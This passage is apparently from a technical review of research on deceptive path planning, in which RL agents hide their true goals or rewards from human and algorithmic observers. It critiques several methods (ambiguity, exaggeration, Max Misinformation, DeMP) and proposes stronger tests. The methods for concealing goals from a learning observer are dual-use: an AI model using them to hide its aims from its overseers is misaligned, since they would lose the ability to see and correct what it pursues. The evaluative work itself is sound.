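Liu and colleagues tested their agents on people as well as on a naive recognition program. They recruited 69 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants saw the first part of a path on a map and estimated how likely each candidate destination was. The instructions warned them that the agent might try to hide its destination.

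The paths came from the 40 grid-map problems and four agents of the 2021 experiment. Each path appeared in three versions, stopping after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the journey. This made 480 pictures, and each participant judged 38 chosen at random.

After seeing a quarter of the path, the participants did little better than chance. They were less accurate overall than the naive program, even on honest paths. The deceptive agents fooled them more often with five candidate destinations than with three. With three candidates, participants who had seen three quarters of the path did slightly better on the ambiguity model's paths than on the honest agent's, although the model is meant to make them do worse.

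That last difference was less than 3 per cent, and Liu and colleagues attributed it to noise. A rough calculation supports them. The participants made about 2,600 judgements, or roughly 110 for each combination of agent, checkpoint and number of candidates, assuming half the maps had three candidates. If we count each judgement as right or wrong, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is about 6 percentage points. But an experiment of this size could also have missed a real benefit of a few points.

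The participants also seemed to suspect the honest agent. Early in its journeys, they rated a decoy above the true goal on average, which gave the honest agent a positive simulation value. The naive program never did this. Liu and colleagues suggest that the participants assumed the agent was pretending to head somewhere else.

Poor guessing could produce the same result without suspicion, because the simulation value compares the true goal with whichever decoy the observer rates highest. Suppose each participant picks one of three destinations at random and puts full confidence in it. The value is +1 for the two thirds who pick a decoy and −1 for the third who pick the true goal, so it averages +0.33. With five destinations it averages +0.6. Since the participants' early accuracy was close to chance, their positive scores are weak evidence that they distrusted the agent.

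A comparison group without the warning would help to separate suspicion from error. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) included one in a study with 320 participants, half of whom knew about the deception. The agents were a team that split equally between two of three destinations. Each participant saw only one policy, which was honest, ambiguous or exaggerated towards a decoy. Participants saw five sample paths that grew longer in five stages. At each stage, they guessed the team's destinations and rated their confidence out of five.

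Both deceptive policies lowered participants' scores, whether or not people had been warned about the deception, and exaggeration lowered them more than ambiguity did. Chen and colleagues had expected the warning to make deception less effective, but it made no consistent difference. They had about 40 people in each condition, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

The scoring rule also mixes accuracy with confidence. Participants received their confidence rating as their score if they got two destinations right, half of it if they got one right, and minus the rating if they got none right. If they had to choose two different destinations out of three, at least one was always right. The penalty would then never apply, and a low score might only mean that the participant felt unsure.

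Still, it makes sense that a warning alone would do little. Someone who thinks a move towards one destination is a feint still has to choose between the other two, and an ambiguous path contains no feint to discount. People's own biases also affect their guesses. Chen and colleagues found that participants judged honest paths more accurately when the team's destinations were close to its starting point. The pattern remained on a mirrored map, so a preference for one side of the screen doesn't explain it. A distant goal may therefore be easier to hide from people, whatever policy the agent uses.

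Savas and colleagues used a measure that suits suspicious observers better. They showed 240 people a map with four possible goals and asked them to name the second most likely goal as well as the most likely. They compared their own exaggerating agent with two others. One was supposed to visit a decoy first, but the nearest decoy lay on the way to its real goal, so it took an ordinary shortest path. The other started with the shortest path and bent it step by step to make it more deceptive.

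When only the first guess counted, Savas and colleagues' agent did not deceive people significantly more often than the bent path did. When people counted as deceived only if both guesses were wrong, the agent deceived almost as many as before, while the other two deceived far fewer. An observer who distrusts the obvious answer will probably consider the next one, so a single-guess score can overstate how well a goal is hidden.

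Participants in the 2021 experiment received US$4 for finishing the task, however accurate they were, and spent an average of 18 seconds on each picture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this incentive was minimal compared with the stakes in applications where missing a deception could be disastrous. Participants also had little chance to learn any one agent's habits, because the agents were mixed at random. Although they knew to expect deception, they were less accurate than the naive program and therefore a weaker test of concealment.

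A suspicious algorithm would have been a useful comparison, but the only suitable one Liu and colleagues knew of was Masters and Sardina's rule for recognising irrational behaviour. They had built the irrationality model from that rule, so they could not use it as an independent test.

### Algorithms that allow for decoys

Chirra and colleagues designed two algorithms for an observer who knows that Max Misinformation, their anti-reward method, sends the agent to misleading states as well as rewarding ones. Both algorithms group the states the agent visits into clusters, assuming that each cluster contains either the best states or the misleading ones. They then fit a reward to one cluster and ignore the rest. IRL-max uses the cluster the agent visits most, while IRL-random picks a cluster at random.

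Chirra and colleagues tested IRL-max in Four Rooms and Frozen Lake, and IRL-random in random MDPs and the cyber security problem. For each test, they trained a policy on the recovered reward and measured how much true reward it earned. Both algorithms did worse than ordinary IRL. They conclude that Max Misinformation is robust to observers who know about the deception, and that these observers still do better with ordinary IRL.

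The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because these observers know that the agent visits decoys but not how it decides when to visit them. The ranger in the earlier example has three sites worth 10, 3 and 2, and must earn an average of 5.6 a day. She does this by visiting the best site on 45 per cent of days and the worst on 55 per cent. The table shows what poachers would earn on average if they collected the same rewards.

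| Poachers' method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the most visited site is the best, as ordinary IRL would | 2 |
| IRL-max | 2 |
| IRL-random | 6 |
| Copy the ranger | 5.6 |
| Use the ranger's rule and the threshold | 10 |

As before, poachers who know the ranger's rule and the threshold can tell that the less visited of the two sites is the best. IRL-max always picks the more visited one, and IRL-random ignores the number of visits. Neither algorithm works out which reward would have led the ranger's procedure to produce this record.

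IRL-random beats ordinary IRL in this example, so ordinary IRL isn't always the better choice. How well each method does depends on how the agent divides its time. Chirra and colleagues tried each clustering algorithm in only two of their four environments.

A stronger observer would run Max Misinformation on each candidate reward and see which one best reproduced the recordings. If there were too many candidates to try, the observer could generate thousands of random rewards, run the program on each, and train a neural network to infer the reward from the behaviour. Only a test could show how well that would work. Chirra and colleagues have published their code, so an observer could realistically obtain the procedure.

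The agent's predictability would help such an observer, because each visit to a state usually reveals what the agent always does there. Choosing randomly among several deceptive policies before each journey would reduce this problem, but it might also create a new clue. The policies may have different decoys, but they all have to meet the reward threshold, so places that all of them visit are more likely to have real value.

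The clustering test also lacked a case in which the attack was known to work. Chirra and colleagues report clustering attacks only on Max Misinformation, and they take the attacks' poor results as evidence both that their method is robust and that the attacks are weak. A simple check would be to run IRL-max on an agent that follows its honest policy on 60 per cent of journeys and walks to an obvious decoy on the rest. IRL-max ought to recover that agent's reward. If it couldn't, we would learn very little from its failure against Max Misinformation.

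### Observers who learn from each journey

An observer who doesn't know the procedure can still learn to predict the destination by finding out afterwards where each journey went. Suppose the water moves at random between two waterholes, and the ranger sets off in the wrong direction on 70 per cent of days. Poachers who find out each evening where the water was can count the right and wrong starts. After 15 days, there is a 95 per cent chance that they will have counted more wrong starts than right ones. From then on, they can head in the opposite direction to the ranger's first steps and find water 70 per cent of the time.

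Cao and colleagues study this situation under the name repeated deceptive path planning. Their agent makes 400 journeys across a grid with five candidate goals. For each journey,

1. the observer sees the first 40 to 60 per cent of the path and gives each candidate a probability,
2. the agent finishes the journey, receives those probabilities and updates its policy, and
3. the observer receives the whole path and the true goal, and updates its model.

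The observer was a small recurrent neural network that read the agent's coordinates in order. Cao and colleagues first trained it on shortest paths, so it began as a naive observer. After each journey, they made one small adjustment to the network that raised the probability it gave the true goal for that path.

The ambiguity model did fairly well at first, because the observer had little experience of deceptive paths, but its route hardly changed and the observer soon learned to recognise it. DEAM also lost its effect, and by the final journey the observer recognised both agents' goals early in their paths.

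### Training against a moving target

Cao and colleagues propose Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), which first imitates about 10,000 paths from the ambiguity model and then learns at two levels.

The first level updates the policy after every journey. Besides its ordinary reward, the agent gets a bonus of

(1 − probability of the true goal) × reward for the true goal

The true goal is worth 100, so the bonus is 20 if the observer gave it a probability of 0.8 and 80 if the probability was 0.2. The bonus is highest when the observer rules out the true goal. A second term encourages the agent to leave the observer equally unsure about all five candidates, so it is most favourable when the true goal has a probability of 0.2. DeMP therefore combines simulation with dissimulation.

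An agent that learns only at this level adapts to the observer it has just faced, but by the next journey the observer has learned too, so what the agent has learned is always slightly out of date. Cao and colleagues tested such an agent, and the observer gradually learned to predict it.

Every two journeys, DeMP's second level measures how well the policy performs after two ordinary updates, then changes the parameters from which those updates began. The aim is a starting point from which the next few updates will quickly produce a policy that deceives the improved observer. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system learns to adapt quickly as well as learning the task itself.

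DeMP kept the probability of the true goal lower than every other agent did throughout the 400 journeys, though its paths were slightly longer. The grids measured 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares. Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

They also ran the pirate pursuit game with agents and observers that had been through 50, 200 or 400 journeys together. DeMP had the lowest capture rate at each stage, but its rate rose over time, as did the others'. On this evidence, DeMP slows the loss of concealment but doesn't stop it.

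### Does DeMP anticipate the observer?

Cao and colleagues attribute the advantage to anticipation. They prove that the exact update for the starting point contains a term for how the agent's path will change the observer's next predictions. An agent that followed this term would avoid paths from which the observer could learn too much.

There are good reasons to doubt that this explains the results. To calculate the anticipation term, the agent would need to know how the observer learns, but it receives only the observer's predictions. The program also leaves out second-order derivatives, including this term, to save computation. Finally, the proof considers the case where the second level acts after every journey, and in the experiments DeMP did no better in that case than the agent without a second level.

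More varied paths are a simpler explanation for DeMP's advantage. When Cao and colleagues mapped the similarity of the paths, the one-level agent's paths formed a tight group, while DeMP's spread into new groups as the journeys went on. A network that makes one small adjustment at a time will learn poorly from paths that keep changing. The experiments don't include an agent that chooses at random among many reasonable routes, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from variety alone.

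### What the feedback favours

Learning the true goal after every journey helps the observer, and this is realistic for a cash truck because anyone can see where it stops. The agent's feedback is much less realistic, because robbers wouldn't tell the truck company how likely they had thought each bank was. At best, the company might notice where they had been waiting, which would reveal their favourite guess but not the other probabilities.

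The observer also makes poor use of its data. It updates its model once after each journey, using only that journey, although by the end it has seen 400 complete paths, each labelled with the correct answer. A determined adversary would keep all the paths and retrain on them. DeMP might still deceive such an adversary, but its success against the slower learner doesn't establish that.

A more basic problem is that Cao and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the true goal changes between journeys. They describe picking it at random before every journey in one passage, but picking a start and a goal once for the whole experiment in another. The agent's only input is its own position, so it could not detect a change of goal, which suggests that the goal stays the same.

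If so, an observer who learns the true goal after the first journey could name it correctly on the other 399 without looking at the path, whatever route the agent took. The experiment would then partly measure how long the neural network takes to learn that the goal never changes. Giving the agent a new goal each day, and including that goal in its input, would test concealment more fairly because the observer would have to infer the goal from the path.

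Another gap in the printed bonus is that it doesn't require the agent to reach the true goal. A journey also ends if the agent reaches a decoy or takes 150 steps, so an agent could collect the bonus on a failed journey. This probably wasn't common, given the modest path costs, but confirming that would require knowing the share of journeys that reached the true goal.

### How to judge a claim of reward privacy

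These tests suggest four questions to ask of any claim that a policy hides its reward.

1. **Which observer did the policy face?** A warning doesn't make someone a strong observer, and neither does an algorithm designed for deceptive agents. The observer should first succeed against an honest agent and a crude deceiver. Otherwise, its failure against the new policy may only show that it is a poor observer.
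2. **How many journeys did the observer see?** A result for one journey doesn't carry over to many. If the observer was still improving when the experiment ended, the result applies only up to that point. A fresh observer, trained on all the recordings at once, gives a better idea of what they reveal.
3. **What did each side know?** In the hardest test, the observer knows the candidate rewards, the reward threshold and the concealment program, and lacks only the true reward and the agent's random choices. The agent should get no feedback that a real adversary would keep to itself.
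4. **Which score did the researchers use, and what did they compare it with?** The score should match the harm, such as the rate of capture or the reward that an adversary gains. It needs comparison with an honest agent on the same maps and with pure guessing. The researchers should also report how often the agent reached its goal and how much reward it gave up.

Suppose a company says that its patrol planner cuts poachers' accuracy from 90 to 50 per cent. That is no better than guessing if there are two waterholes, but two and a half times as good as guessing if there are five. If the company tested the planner on a program that saw half of one patrol and assumed the ranger was honest, the claim covers only poachers who watch once and suspect nothing. Before relying on the planner against poachers who return every week, a park would need to see the test repeated with an observer who had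 the planner's code and a season of complete patrol records.
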